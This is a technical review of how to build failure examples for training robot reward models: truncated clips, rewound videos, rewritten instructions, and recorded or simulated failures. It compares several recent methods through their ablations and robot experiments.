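A clip that ends with the middle drawer halfway out shows the right cabinet and drawer, so a model can identify it as a failure only from how far the drawer has moved. The Done Detector in Żołna and colleagues' grid world learned from similarly incomplete clips. Lee and colleagues apply the idea to real robot videos by cutting each successful recording at early, middle and late points. They keep the original instruction and grade each clip from 1 to 4 for how much of the task it completes.

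A demonstration has to be cut before the robot finishes the task, but recordings don't mark that moment. Suppose a demonstration has 60 frames, the drawer is fully open at frame 48, and the arm backs away for the remaining frames. If the builder cuts at a random frame, about 20% of the resulting negatives show a finished task. If a yes-or-no classifier judges the final frame and trains on one clip for each full video, its ideal score for a success falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. If the builder cuts only in the last quarter to get the closest near-misses, 12 of the 15 possible clips show an open drawer, and the ideal score drops to 0.56.

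Late cuts are also the most useful for training a reward model. Lee and colleagues describe a robot that was told to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel, but was still holding it above the towel when the video ended. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. A successful demonstration cut just before the gripper opens shows the same scene, but is labeled with a lower grade. Checking the last frame of each clip is therefore better than cutting early to be safe. Lee and colleagues use a vision-language model to compare every clip with its grade, and they keep only the clips that match.

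Training on unfinished clips could also teach a model to treat the arm's retreat as the sign of success, because full recordings often end with the arm pulling back and unfinished clips seldom do. A policy could then earn reward by reaching for the drawer and withdrawing without opening it. Playing the approach backwards provides a negative example of this, since it shows the arm backing away from a closed drawer.

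### Playing part of it backwards

*ReWiND* trains its reward model to predict progress of *t*/*T* for videos that match the instruction and zero for videos that don't. These examples alone would never show a robot losing progress it had made.

The remedy is to rewind. The procedure picks a random frame *i*, plays the video up to that point, then plays a random number *k* of the preceding frames in reverse. The rest of the recording goes unused. The loss is

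$$\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t},c)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i},\,o_{i-1:i-t}],c)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

where the left sum covers the forward part and the right sum the reversed part. Take a 16-frame video of the middle drawer opening, with *i* = 12 and *k* = 5. The target climbs to 12/16, or 0.75, while the drawer slides out, then falls to 7/16, or 0.44, while it slides back in. In Robohub's *Teaching robot policies without new demonstrations* (2025), an interview with two of the researchers, Jiahui Zhang and Jesse Zhang describe the result as "making progress then undoing progress".

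The researchers rewind 80% of the training videos. In a tenth of those, they rewind only the last three frames to imitate attempts that almost succeed. Independently of the rewinding, they give 20% of the videos a mismatched instruction and a target of zero. This leaves only 16% of the videos as ordinary demonstrations with the right instruction. They chose these rates in small early experiments and did little tuning.

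They tested the reward model in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, after training it on five demonstrations for each of 20 tasks plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. For each of 17 new tasks, they collected two failed rollouts, two near-successes and two successes, and measured how well the average scores ranked the three groups, using a correlation where 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relation. They also measured how closely the score followed time in successful demonstrations of the new tasks.

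| Version of the reward model | Follows time in new successful demonstrations | Orders failures, near-successes and successes |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Without extra wordings of each instruction | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| With a position marker on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Without the Meta-World demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.18 |

Removing rewinding hurt the model's performance more on the rollouts than on the demonstrations, as expected if rewinding teaches the model what failure looks like. With only three groups to order, swapping two neighbours lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. If the researchers averaged over tasks, a model would get 0.82 by ordering the groups correctly in 11 of the 17 tasks and making one such swap in each of the others.

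The position marker tells the network where each frame falls in the sequence. Adding it to every frame made predicted progress match time more closely on successful demonstrations but worsened the ordering of rollouts, probably because the network could then predict progress by counting frames. Testing only on successful demonstrations would therefore have favored the wrong version. The full method marks only the first frame.

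The version in the last row did not have the 100 demonstrations from the simulator. It still trained on rewound and mismatched videos from hundreds of thousands of real-robot recordings, but it could barely rank the simulator's rollouts. At least in this small model, whose image and text encoders are frozen, the near-misses had to come from the environment where the policy would train.

The researchers did not train a version without mismatched instructions, so their contribution is unknown. The progress target has no ablation either.

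Policies trained with the full model's reward reached 79% success on eight new Meta-World tasks, compared with about 40% for the best earlier reward model. On a pair of low-cost physical arms, an hour of training raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. In both settings, an outside signal marked each success and triggered a bonus on top of the learned score. In the simulator the bonus was 200, while the learned score could add at most 1 per step over at most 128 steps. The reward model therefore guided the policy towards the goal but did not have to decide when the policy had reached it. In the interview, the two researchers name automatic success detection as a next step.

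Rewinding can also produce videos of things that cannot happen. In a reversed video of a robot pouring beans into a bowl, the beans fly up into the cup. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that it should be harmless, because no policy will ever produce such a sequence, so its reward doesn't matter. They are right about the reward for impossible videos, but training on them can still affect how the network scores real ones. The network can learn to lower the reward when beans fly upwards, without checking how many are in the bowl. It may then keep giving a high score to a real failure, such as pouring beside the bowl, because no beans fly upwards. The method suits tasks that a robot can physically undo, like opening a drawer or lifting a cup.

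Some reversed videos still show success. Wiping a table, for example, looks much the same in either direction, so a rewound video of it is mislabelled. A recording that continues after the task is done causes a milder error. If a drawer is open by frame 12 of 16 and the procedure rewinds the last three frames, the target falls from 1 to 0.81 while the drawer stays open and only the arm moves.

The researchers found that their reward, trained on rewound demonstrations, did not improve a policy that confidently did the wrong task. They attribute this to a penalty in their training method that keeps the policy near its starting behaviour, and to the time it takes to unlearn a habit.

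### Requiring the score to rise

Alakuijala and colleagues use the order of the frames without creating any new videos. Their model scores each video after every frame, and they add a penalty whenever the score drops from one frame to the next in a successful demonstration:

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\max\big(0,\;S(v^i_{1:t},c^i)-S(v^i_{1:t+1},c^i)\big)$$

Here *S* is the score, *v* a video, *c* its instruction, *N* the number of videos, and α the penalty's weight. If the scores over four frames are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the penalty before weighting is 0.1. A constant score has no penalty, so the penalty can't teach a model anything by itself. The rest of the loss trains the model to pick out the true instruction for each video, and the true video for each instruction, from the other pairs in the batch.

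On the 19 fixed-scene tests, adding the penalty raised accuracy from 80.0% to 88.4%, a gain of less than two tests. The researchers also chose the best of four values of α using those same tests. All four values did better than no penalty, by between 2 and 8 points, so it is believable that the penalty helps, but the size of the gain is not reliable.

Policies trained with the full model's reward succeeded 72% of the time on average across six Meta-World tasks that the model had not trained on. The average was 59% with a version of Nair and colleagues' classifier, including its reversed image pairs, and 41% with only a task-completion signal. The uncertainty is about ten points for each of the two learned rewards. Every learned reward was combined with the completion signal, which had 50 times the weight.

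For its own comparison, *ReWiND* trained Alakuijala and colleagues' model on the 100 successful Meta-World demonstrations. On successful videos of new tasks, the model's score followed time fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62. On rollouts, its correlation with the true order was −0.18, so it was slightly more likely to rank failures above successes than the reverse. The comparison is a little unfair, since Alakuijala and colleagues normally add failed attempts to the training data. But it shows that a model can learn from successes that scores should rise without learning when they shouldn't.

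### Writing an instruction that almost fits

For each successful video, Lee and colleagues generate four new instructions, one for each grade from 1 to 4. The original instruction keeps its grade of 5. A grade of 1 means that the final state in the video shows no change relevant to the instruction, and a 5 means that it meets every requirement. Because the same video appears with all five grades, a model can't fit the labels without using the instruction.

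Their example is a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on a stove. It goes through five stages.

1. **Cleaning the text.** Qwen3, a small open language model from Alibaba, corrects spelling and grammar without changing the meaning. This probably has a useful side effect. Typing errors would otherwise appear mostly in instructions that people wrote. The generated instructions never have a grade of 5, so a model could treat a typing error as a hint of success.
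2. **Describing the video.** OpenAI's GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second, including the last, along with the original instruction. It lists the visible objects and their positions, then the robot's actions, then the final state. Here the description would record where the pepper started, that the robot picked it up, and that it ended in the pot.
3. **Planning the failures.** Working from that text, GPT-5 mini proposes a different way to fall short for each grade, in strict order from 1 to 4. Each proposal may mention only visible objects. It must not already be true at the start, which rules out "keep the pot on the stove", and it must not follow from the original task, which rules out "move the pepper". For grades 3 and 4, it must keep the same target object.
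4. **Writing the instructions.** Qwen3 turns the plan into one short command per grade and sees its earlier commands as it goes. For the pepper video, Lee and colleagues give "clean the pot on the stove" as an example of no success and "place pepper in the shelf" as one of partial progress, because the robot did handle the pepper. A 4 might ask for the pepper to stand upright in the pot when it is lying on its side.
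5. **Checking the result.** GPT-5 mini looks at the frames again, together with the new instruction and its grade, and decides whether they match. A rejection sends the set back for another attempt.

This is too slow to run while a robot trains, so Lee and colleagues use it once to build a dataset and then train a single model on it. The training set has 45,072 video-instruction pairs, each with a grade. RoboArena supplies 7,337 of them, and the other 37,735 come from Open X-Embodiment, as successes, clips or rewritten instructions. RT-1, one of the Open X-Embodiment datasets, provides 3,988 training pairs from at most 1,200 videos. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, while keeping its image encoder fixed.

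The most obvious danger is that the video satisfies an instruction meant to be a near-miss. If GPT-5 mini misses that the pot is on the back burner, "put the pepper in the pot on the back burner" could enter the data with a grade of 4 although it deserves a 5. The last stage checks the images again, so it should catch many such cases. But the model doing the check also wrote the description and the plan, so it may well misread the frames the same way again. A different model, or a person looking at a sample, would be more independent.

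*CounterAlign* (2026) also rewrites the instructions on successful demonstrations, and uses the resulting pairs to train a discriminator that rewards individual robot actions. It treats the mismatched pairs as either negative or unlabelled. Leaving them unlabelled makes sense for single actions, because reaching for the cabinet is correct for both "open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer". The correction that Xu and Denil used for policy rollouts could account for the share of rewritten pairs that still match, without the need to identify each one.

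A second danger is partial credit for reaching the wrong goal. If the instruction is "place pepper in the shelf" and the robot puts the pepper in the pot, the pepper is no nearer to where it should be, yet the pair earns more than one in which the robot never moved. Under the guidelines for the final check, missing a central requirement such as the location can still earn a 3. Suppose a policy in training can always put the pepper in the pot but succeeds at the shelf with probability *p*, and that the shelf earns 5 for a success and 1 for a failure. Aiming for the shelf then earns 1 + 4*p* on average, so the policy does better with the pot until *p* exceeds one half. The threshold would be one quarter if the pot earned a 2, and the shelf would always be the better choice if the pot earned a 1.

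Lee and colleagues have evidence for graded rewards. In three simulated tasks, policies learned almost as well from a learned progress score as from the true reward, and clearly worse from a learned score of success or failure. But the simulator measured progress toward the instructed goal, so the experiment supports giving credit for opening the correct drawer halfway and doesn't test whether opening a different drawer should earn credit.

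The checking prompt also contains conflicting rules about the wrong object. It gives handling the wrong object as an example of grade 1, later lists wrong object identity as a reason for a 3, and elsewhere tells the model to reject any pair in which the instruction's main object doesn't match the one in the video. A video of the top drawer opening, paired with the instruction "open the middle drawer", could therefore get a 1, get a 3, or never reach the training set. How many of these contrasts survived depends on how GPT-5 mini resolved the conflict. Robometer lacked such contrasts on the drawer tasks, so a builder who copies the pipeline should first rewrite the prompt to give the wrong object a single grade, then count the surviving pairs by type.

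The style of a written instruction can also reveal its grade. A language model told to add a requirement that the video doesn't meet will tend to write longer, more specific commands, and a reward model could learn to give these lower grades. Lee and colleagues ask for commands that match the original's wording and complexity. A builder can test whether this worked by training a small classifier to predict the grade from the instruction alone. If the classifier does better than guessing, the text still contains clues to the grade.

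### What the RoboReward ablation measured

To see how much each kind of made negative contributes, Lee and colleagues also trained their 4-billion-parameter model with the negatives made by writing new instructions but without those made by clipping videos. The table compares this version's average grading error on their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, with the errors of versions trained on all the made negatives and on none. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 on average.

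| Training data for the 4B model | Whole benchmark | Open X-Embodiment groups | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 1.036 | 0.929 |
| Successes and RoboArena | 1.450 | 1.48 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus written instructions | 1.075 | 1.09 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus written instructions and clips | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.806 |

The whole-benchmark figure averages 23 groups of videos with equal weight, including RoboArena. The two figures with two decimals in the middle column follow from that by arithmetic.

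Training on successes and RoboArena alone made the model worse than no reward training, probably because every Open X-Embodiment video in that mixture had a grade of 5. Adding written instructions reversed most of this decline, but the model still did slightly worse than the original. Training improved the overall score only after Lee and colleagues added clips. Without clips, a demonstration video paired with its own instruction is always a complete success, so training doesn't teach the model to check whether the robot finished.

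These gains are weaker evidence about real failures than their size suggests. The 22 Open X-Embodiment groups make up 96% of the overall score, and their failures come from the same pipeline as the training negatives. Lee and colleagues kept the original task descriptions separate between training and testing, so the test instructions are new, but the kinds of failure are the same as in training.

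Human checking doesn't remove this advantage, because it can't add kinds of failure that the pipeline never produced. Each test example had one annotator, who could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning, and Lee and colleagues dropped any example the annotator disagreed with. That makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, although the reasoning may have swayed some annotators.

RoboArena avoids the problem because it uses real failures and human grades. There, the three trained versions perform about equally well, and all beat the original model. The improvement seems to come from RoboArena's own training examples, which include real failures from the same robot, since the version trained without negatives made from successful demonstrations did just as well.

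The reverse experiment, training on negatives made from successful demonstrations without any RoboArena data and then testing on RoboArena, is missing. It would show how much these negatives could help builders who have no recorded failures, which is most builders.

The real-robot results are stronger evidence that the finished model is useful. Lee and colleagues further trained a policy, pretrained on another robot dataset, on a physical arm for 6,000 steps per task, with episodes of up to 70 steps. The policy's only reward was a grade at the end of each episode. The reward model's training data included neither the tasks nor the setting. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

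| Source of reward | Move the monkey onto the towel | Pull the drawer out |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model achieved most of the gain that a human judge produced on the drawer task and nearly two-thirds of it on the monkey task. With 20 trials, the drawer gap between 80% and 90% is two attempts, so those results are close to a tie. The monkey gap is larger, but still only five attempts.

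This test doesn't depend on the benchmark's labels, so it addresses the concern that the model had only learned the pipeline's quirks. It doesn't show which part of the training data was responsible for the result, because Lee and colleagues didn't train policies with the versions that lacked clips or written instructions, or with the original Qwen3-VL. Each scene also had only one drawer to pull or one toy to move, so neither task could test whether the model would reward the right action on the wrong object.

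## Recorded and staged failures

Cutting off the end of a successful robot video, rewinding it or rewriting its instruction adds no new footage. If a demonstrator opened the middle drawer cleanly, no negative made from that recording will show the gripper slipping off the handle or knocking a mug from the cabinet. To get examples of accidents, a builder has to record attempts that went wrong, or stage them on hardware or in a simulator.

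### Where reward models and people disagree

Tian and colleagues argue that reward models need recordings of real bad behaviour. They first measure how well three current models perform without such recordings. ReWiND trains on successful demonstrations and rewound versions of them. GVL prompts a general-purpose vision-language model, here GPT-5, to reason about the frames and score each one. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels derived from simple rules.

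The test uses rollouts from RoboArena, where a person gives each attempt a score from 0 to 100. For two rollouts of the same task with different human scores, the reward model should prefer the one the person preferred. If *P* is the set of such pairs for task *c* and *D* is the share the model gets wrong, the overall accuracy is

$$A = 1 - \frac{\sum_c |P_c|\, D_c}{\sum_c |P_c|}$$

and guessing scores 0.5. The tasks fall into seven categories, in rising order of difficulty: picking and placing, pushing and pulling, opening and closing, stacking, reorienting, pouring, and using tools. On picking and placing, the three models scored 0.72 to 0.77. On reorienting and pouring, they fell to the low and middle 0.6s, and on tool use to between 0.52 and 0.62.

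Two recordings show reward models failing to penalize mistakes. In one, a two-armed robot has to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models still give high rewards. In the other, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. In both cases, the robot's motion resembles progress, and models learn to reward such motion from successful demonstrations.

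The accuracy figures probably reflect two other problems as well as this one. Tian and colleagues score a rollout by adding up its per-frame rewards, which favours early progress. Over ten frames, a robot that jumps to 0.6 at once and stalls there totals 6.0, while one that climbs steadily and finishes the task totals 5.5. Even a model with perfect per-frame scores would therefore rank the pair wrongly. People would also agree less often about two messy pours than about a missed grasp, so some of the decline may come from the tasks themselves.

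### Failure examples in the prompt

Tian and colleagues tested whether examples of bad behaviour help by adding them to GVL's prompt, without retraining anything. They used only GVL because it accepts examples this way. They tried three versions, each adding to the one before.

1. **Descriptions.** A language model condensed the RoboArena evaluators' comments on a task into a short list of common failures, such as grasping the right object and then failing to release it. Accuracy did not improve significantly.
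2. **Descriptions and videos.** Each description came with images from a real failed attempt. Accuracy rose by about 8% on picking and placing and on pushing and pulling, where failures are easy to see. It did not improve on tool use.
3. **Descriptions, videos and per-frame rewards.** The examples also showed how the reward should change during the failed attempt. Accuracy rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

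Even a gain of ten full points would leave tool use no higher than 0.72, where picking and placing began.

The per-frame rewards came from GVL rather than people, because RoboArena has only one score per attempt. The researchers had GVL score each pair of rollouts ten times and kept a set of rewards whose totals ranked the pair as the human did. Random rewards would pass that filter half the time. The filter checks that the worse attempt got the lower total, but gives little evidence that the reward dropped at the right moment. It is encouraging that such rough labels helped, and better ones might help more.

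It isn't entirely clear why the prompts worked. The descriptions come from comments on the same tasks that GVL then scores, so part of the gain may come from knowing how those particular tasks tend to fail. None of the three versions adds successful videos instead, so the experiment can't show whether failures matter or whether any example from the same robot would do. It also tests only how a trained model uses information in its prompt, not how much training on the same failures would change the model.

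Tian and colleagues answer several objections to collecting bad behaviour. One is that vision-language models have already been trained on many accidents in web data. They reply that this data rarely shows robots and lacks human judgements of which robot behaviour to penalise. Another objection is that the models receive no touch, force or sound signals. Tian and colleagues point out that people judge these attempts well without such signals, although an evaluator who also runs the robot may notice more than the camera records.

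A third objection is that estimating a model's uncertainty would take less work than collecting failures. Proponents of collecting failures have their strongest answer to this objection, because nobody can calibrate a false positive rate without failures to measure it on. They are more open to hand-written, checkable rewards, which they expect to complement learned ones.

### Using failures that nobody has scored

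Most recorded failures have no score, and Robometer's training recipe is designed to handle this. Liang and colleagues assembled about one million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, with some human videos and simulated data. The collection includes failed attempts from automated policy trials and from datasets made for failure detection. The final progress value is 1 for a demonstration and the human score for a RoboArena attempt, while an unscored failure has no value.

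Robometer trains on three losses added together. The progress loss and the success loss apply to single videos. The preference loss takes two videos and one instruction, and trains the model to pick the video that satisfies the instruction better:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\big[\mathbf{1}_{y=1}\log q + \mathbf{1}_{y=2}\log(1-q)\big]$$

Here *q* is the model's probability that the first video is better, and *y* is the correct choice. If the first video is a demonstration and the second is an unscored failure, a *q* of 0.7 gives a loss of about 0.36.

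The pairs come from three places:

- **Different outcomes.** Both videos have the same instruction, and one went better, for instance a demonstration and a failure.
- **Different tasks.** These are Robometer's swapped-instruction pairs, in which the video that matches the instruction wins.
- **Rewinding.** Both videos come from one demonstration, and the losing copy runs partly backwards.

Every video is cut down to eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

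The network chooses between videos with a separate output, so the preference loss can affect a failed attempt's progress score only through the layers that the outputs share. Many other preference methods compute the probability of preferring one video from the difference between the two videos' rewards, so each comparison pushes the scores themselves apart.

The network may also learn a shortcut from these pairs, because a demonstration is always preferred to an unscored failure. If people operated the robot in the demonstrations and policies produced the failures, the network could rank many pairs correctly by recognising how a person moves the arm. It would then score a policy's successes like failures. Fixing the number of frames removes one clue to who controlled the robot, and pairing successful policy rollouts with failed ones would remove another.

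The ablations separate the effect of the preference loss from the effect of the failures. Liang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in the LIBERO simulator with 1,709 successful demonstrations and 1,929 generated failures, and tested on tasks outside the training set. They repeated the comparison with the full collection, testing on 976 recordings from three institutions that no model had trained on. The ranking columns use Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the model puts every pair of attempts in the right order and 0 when it does no better than chance.

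| Training | Follows time, simulator | Ranks attempts, simulator | Follows time, new recordings | Ranks attempts, new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress loss only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Preference loss added, no failures | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Failures added | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

On the new recordings, training on failures raised τ from 0.54 to 0.64. If there are no ties, this means the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from about 77% to 82%. The gap between the average final rewards of successes and failures also widened, from 0.24 to 0.32. The score's agreement with elapsed time in successful videos barely changed.

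On the new recordings, training with swapped instructions and rewound videos raised τ by 0.23, and then adding failures raised it by another 0.10. In the simulator, the first step raised τ by 0.11 and the failures by 0.18. The failures may have helped more there because they came from the same simulator as the test. Adding 1,929 trajectories to the original 1,709 also more than doubled the data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of failures.

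Another result suggests that failures are of little use to a model without suitable prior training. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on RoboFAC, a set of about 11,000 trajectories of robot failures and corrections, which raised its τ for ranking RoboFAC attempts from 0.436 to 0.802. The general-purpose model on which Robometer is built reached only 0.102 after the same fine-tuning. Similarly, a 500-million-parameter version of ReWiND's network, trained from scratch on the full collection including its failures, scored 0.01 on the new recordings.

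Liang and colleagues warn that Robometer may miss rare or task-specific failures outside the main patterns in its data. It also can't detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

### An early attempt to sort failures by kind

Before these large collections, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adapt2Reward*, tried to learn more from a small number of simulated failures. They started from a model trained on videos of people, which could tell closing a drawer from opening one but often missed that a drawer was not fully closed. They had 560 robot videos per task, some of successes and some of failures.

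The obvious approach is a yes-or-no loss on success. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained this way gave high rewards to failed attempts at a task it hadn't trained on. They suspected that it had become overconfident about the few successes it knew, so they gave it more detail about the failures. For each task, an algorithm sorts the failed videos into three clusters by visual similarity, and repeats the sorting after every pass through the data. Each cluster has its own failure prompt, a short string of learned numbers placed before the instruction. For a failed video *v* in cluster *k*\*, training raises

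$$\frac{e^{v\cdot f_{k^*}/\tau}}{e^{v\cdot t/\tau}+\sum_{k} e^{v\cdot f_k/\tau}}$$

where *t* is the network's encoding of the plain instruction, *f* is its encoding of the instruction with a failure prompt, and τ here is a constant that sets how sharply the model must choose. A failed attempt at "close the drawer" moves towards its own cluster's text and away from the plain instruction. Successful videos move the other way. When a robot uses the model, the reward is simply how well the video matches the plain instruction.

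On four simulated tasks with no robot videos in training, the robot succeeded 53% of the time on average across several training mixtures, versus 35% with the best earlier reward. The earlier rewards trained without failures, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the method. In an ablation, adding failures helped, and the clusters helped more than the yes-or-no loss.

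A mixture of failures worked better than a single kind. Some came from a robot moving at random, and others were near-successes, which the researchers produced by adding noise to successful runs or by running trained policies. This fits the wider pattern that each way of collecting failures misses some kinds. Clustering the failures requires no human labels beyond success or failure, but the clusters aren't guaranteed to match causes. Drawers left half-open for different reasons may look alike, and a single missed grasp may look different when filmed from two sides.

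### Staging failures in a simulator

*DenseReward* (July 2026) deliberately produces each kind of failure, so the cause is known from the start. Its simulated robot moves an object into a container in five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. One program generates up to 50 candidate grasps, and another plans a collision-free path. The pipeline then alters the run to cause a chosen type of failure.

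| Kind of run | How the pipeline causes it | Score during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Turns off collision avoidance | Rises until the collision, then decays |
| Miss | Shifts the grasp target so the gripper closes on air | Rises until the missed grasp, then decays |
| Fall | Adds random rotations while carrying the object | Rises until the drop, then decays |
| Jitter | Adds small random noise to the joints at every step | Follows the task, but scaled down |
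| Recovery | Lets the robot collide, then plans a clear path | Drops at the collision, then climbs again |

The simulator records when the gripper touches the object and when the object leaves the table, so the phases and the moment of failure need no human annotation.

A spoiled run can still succeed. A shifted grasp may catch the edge of the object, and labelling that run negative would be wrong. Automatic checks therefore discard runs that don't match their intended kind. In a miss, for example, the object must hardly have moved, and in a fall, the robot must first have held it well above the table. The lower score for jittery runs is meant to penalise shaky execution, even where the robot completes the task, and the listed checks don't require the task to fail. Reusing these runs with yes-or-no labels therefore requires checking where the object ended up.

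Each staged scene contains one object and one container, so the robot has no wrong object to pick up, and a model can score the scene without using the instruction, as it can with unfinished clips. The model's prompt lists a wrong target among the events that should lower the reward, but none of the perturbations produces one. This failure would be easy to add by placing a second object in the scene and planning a clean grasp of it.

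Of the 26,579 episodes in the full dataset, 12,481 come from this pipeline. The rest come from two other simulators and from DROID, a set of real-robot recordings that contributes 1,486 failures. The paper explains how the pipeline labels its own episodes frame by frame, but not how the other 14,098 got their scores. This omission matters most for DROID, because real-robot recordings have no simulator to track when an object slipped.

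The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to read the current frame and two earlier ones, name the kind of failure if the score has just dropped, and give a score between 0 and 1. The table shows the average error per frame on held-out episodes.

| Model | All sources | DROID (real robot) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseReward | 0.081 | 0.259 |
| DenseReward trained without failures | 0.131 | Not reported |
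| RoboReward, 8B | 0.230 | 0.484 |
| The original vision-language model | 0.289 | 0.532 |
| Robometer | 0.366 | 0.521 |

Training DenseReward without failures raised its error from 0.081 to 0.131, so failures account for about a third of its lead over RoboReward. However, the ablation also removed around two-thirds of the episodes, which by itself could raise the error. The rest of the lead probably comes from training on the same sources and scoring rules as the test. The other models learned different conventions. For instance, Robometer's targets rise in a straight line through a demonstration, so it would show some error here even if its predictions for a successful episode matched those targets exactly.

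The error on real recordings is three times the overall error, so much of the overall accuracy comes from simulated data. Even so, the error on real recordings is about half that of the other models.

On a physical arm, adding DenseReward's score to an existing training method raised success from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each rate comes from ten trials, so the gains amount to two and three more successes. The first version of the *DenseReward* paper reported larger gains, from 40% to 80% and from 30% to 70%. In both versions, as in ReWiND's experiments, a separate signal marked when the task was complete.

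### What each source costs and covers

A single accuracy figure does not show how the sources differ. The entries for constructed negatives refer to the methods described earlier, which cut, rewind or relabel successful demonstrations.

| Source | Cost | Safety | Coverage of what a policy does | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempts scored by people | Robot time, resets and a judge for every attempt | Needs supervision; objects and hardware can break | Good for the policies and robots recorded | Reliable about the outcome, silent about the moment it went wrong |
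| Real failures without scores | Little, if the lab was running the robot anyway | No added risk | The same | Only that the attempt was worse than a success |
| Failures staged in simulation | Engineering first, then computing time | No physical risk | Only the kinds somebody programmed | Exact about the event; the designer chooses the numbers |
| Negatives made from successes | Computing time and checks | No physical risk | Wrong goals and unfinished attempts, but no accidents | Depend on where the cut falls and who checks the text |

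Recorded failures take little extra work to collect, because robot laboratories already produce them. Tian and colleagues therefore mainly ask laboratories to stop deleting bad runs, and only secondarily to provoke failures under controlled conditions. Scoring the runs takes more work, but Robometer avoids most of it by using pairs.

A robot can miss a cup repeatedly without harm, but it can't safely spill hot water near a person to supply a negative example. Simulation is the natural source for such dangerous failures, but Tian and colleagues regard simulated failures as a complement to real ones, because simulators reproduce contact and rare events imperfectly. They propose a loop in which real failures improve the simulator, the simulator produces variations on them, and the reward model trains on both before the next deployment.

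### Can made negatives replace real failures?

The first version of *DenseReward* claimed that failures built from successful videos can't capture what goes wrong when a robot acts. The later version claims only that these failures don't contain physical events like drops and collisions. This is true by construction, but a reward model may not need to train on a dropped cup to recognise one, since pretraining on ordinary video may already have taught it what dropping looks like.

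Robometer's ablation is the best evidence that real failures add something. The version without failures already had swapped instructions and rewound videos, and adding failures still improved it, even on robots and scenes outside the training data. A failure-detection test by Liang and colleagues also suggests this. They compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model, whose negatives are mostly made from successes, on 100 attempts by a real arm, 70 of them failures. Robometer had the higher average F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, at 0.81 to 0.74. Its lead was widest on folding a towel and pulling out a tissue, but RoboReward did better on stirring a pot.

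The evidence against relying on real failures comes from Lee and colleagues' ablation, in which RoboArena's human-scored attempts helped only on RoboArena. Tian and colleagues' prompting experiment doesn't contradict this, because it takes its failures from RoboArena and also tests on RoboArena. Both results are consistent with failures teaching a model most about the robot, cameras and tasks they came from. But the other failures in Lee and colleagues' benchmark were artificial, so their result doesn't show whether real failures from one platform help with real failures on another robot.

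That experiment would train on one robot's failures, test on another's, and compare the result with training on an equal number of made negatives. Robometer's gain on new recordings suggests that failures can carry over when they come from many sources, but its ablation adds them all at once, so it doesn't show which ones produced the gain.

Made negatives are a poor substitute for accidents, and accidents from one laboratory are a poor substitute for variety.

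Even a varied collection of failures may lack the mistakes that a policy learns when it is trained with the reward model, because the failures come from policies that people trained for other purposes, mostly by imitation. Artificially constructed negatives have the same limit.

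## Choosing the mix and testing the reward before training on it

Every source of negatives leaves out some failures, so a builder has to combine several and then test whether the trained reward model is good enough to train a policy on. Both steps start from a few hundred attempts by that policy.

### From a list of failures to a mix of negatives

The builder sorts the policy's failed attempts by what went wrong, then adds failures the policy doesn't make yet but might learn, such as blocking the camera. Each kind of failure needs a source of training negatives and a separate source of test examples.

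| Failure at "open the middle drawer" | Training negatives | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arm never reaches the cabinet | The policy's early attempts | Full-length recordings of a lost or idle arm |
| Drawer halfway open | Successful videos cut short, with the last frame checked | Real attempts that stalled |
| Top drawer open instead | Top-drawer demonstrations with the instruction changed | Attempts by a policy that chose the wrong drawer |
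| Drawer opened, then shut | Rewound demonstrations | Real attempts that undid their progress |
| Grip slips, or something falls | Recorded or staged failures | Accidents on the same robot |
| Camera blocked, or another trick that raises the score | Recent rollouts from the policy in training | High-scoring rollouts judged by a person |

The last two columns differ on purpose, because a model can score well on a test built the same way as its training negatives just by recognising how the negatives were made.

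Next come the shares. Suppose source *j* supplies a share *w* of the negatives, and a fraction *f* of its examples are mislabelled successes. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the earlier formulas for rollouts and swapped instructions combine into one ideal score for a success:

$$D^* = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j w_j f_j}$$

One example mix has 30% rollouts from a policy that succeeds half the time, 30% swapped instructions of which 5% are still true, 20% clips of which a fifth end too late, and 20% correctly relabelled top-drawer demonstrations. The false negatives add up to 0.15 + 0.015 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.205 of the mix, so a success scores 0.83. The rollouts cause almost three-quarters of the drop from 1. If a person or a second model filters the rollouts until only 10% are successes, the score rises to 0.92.

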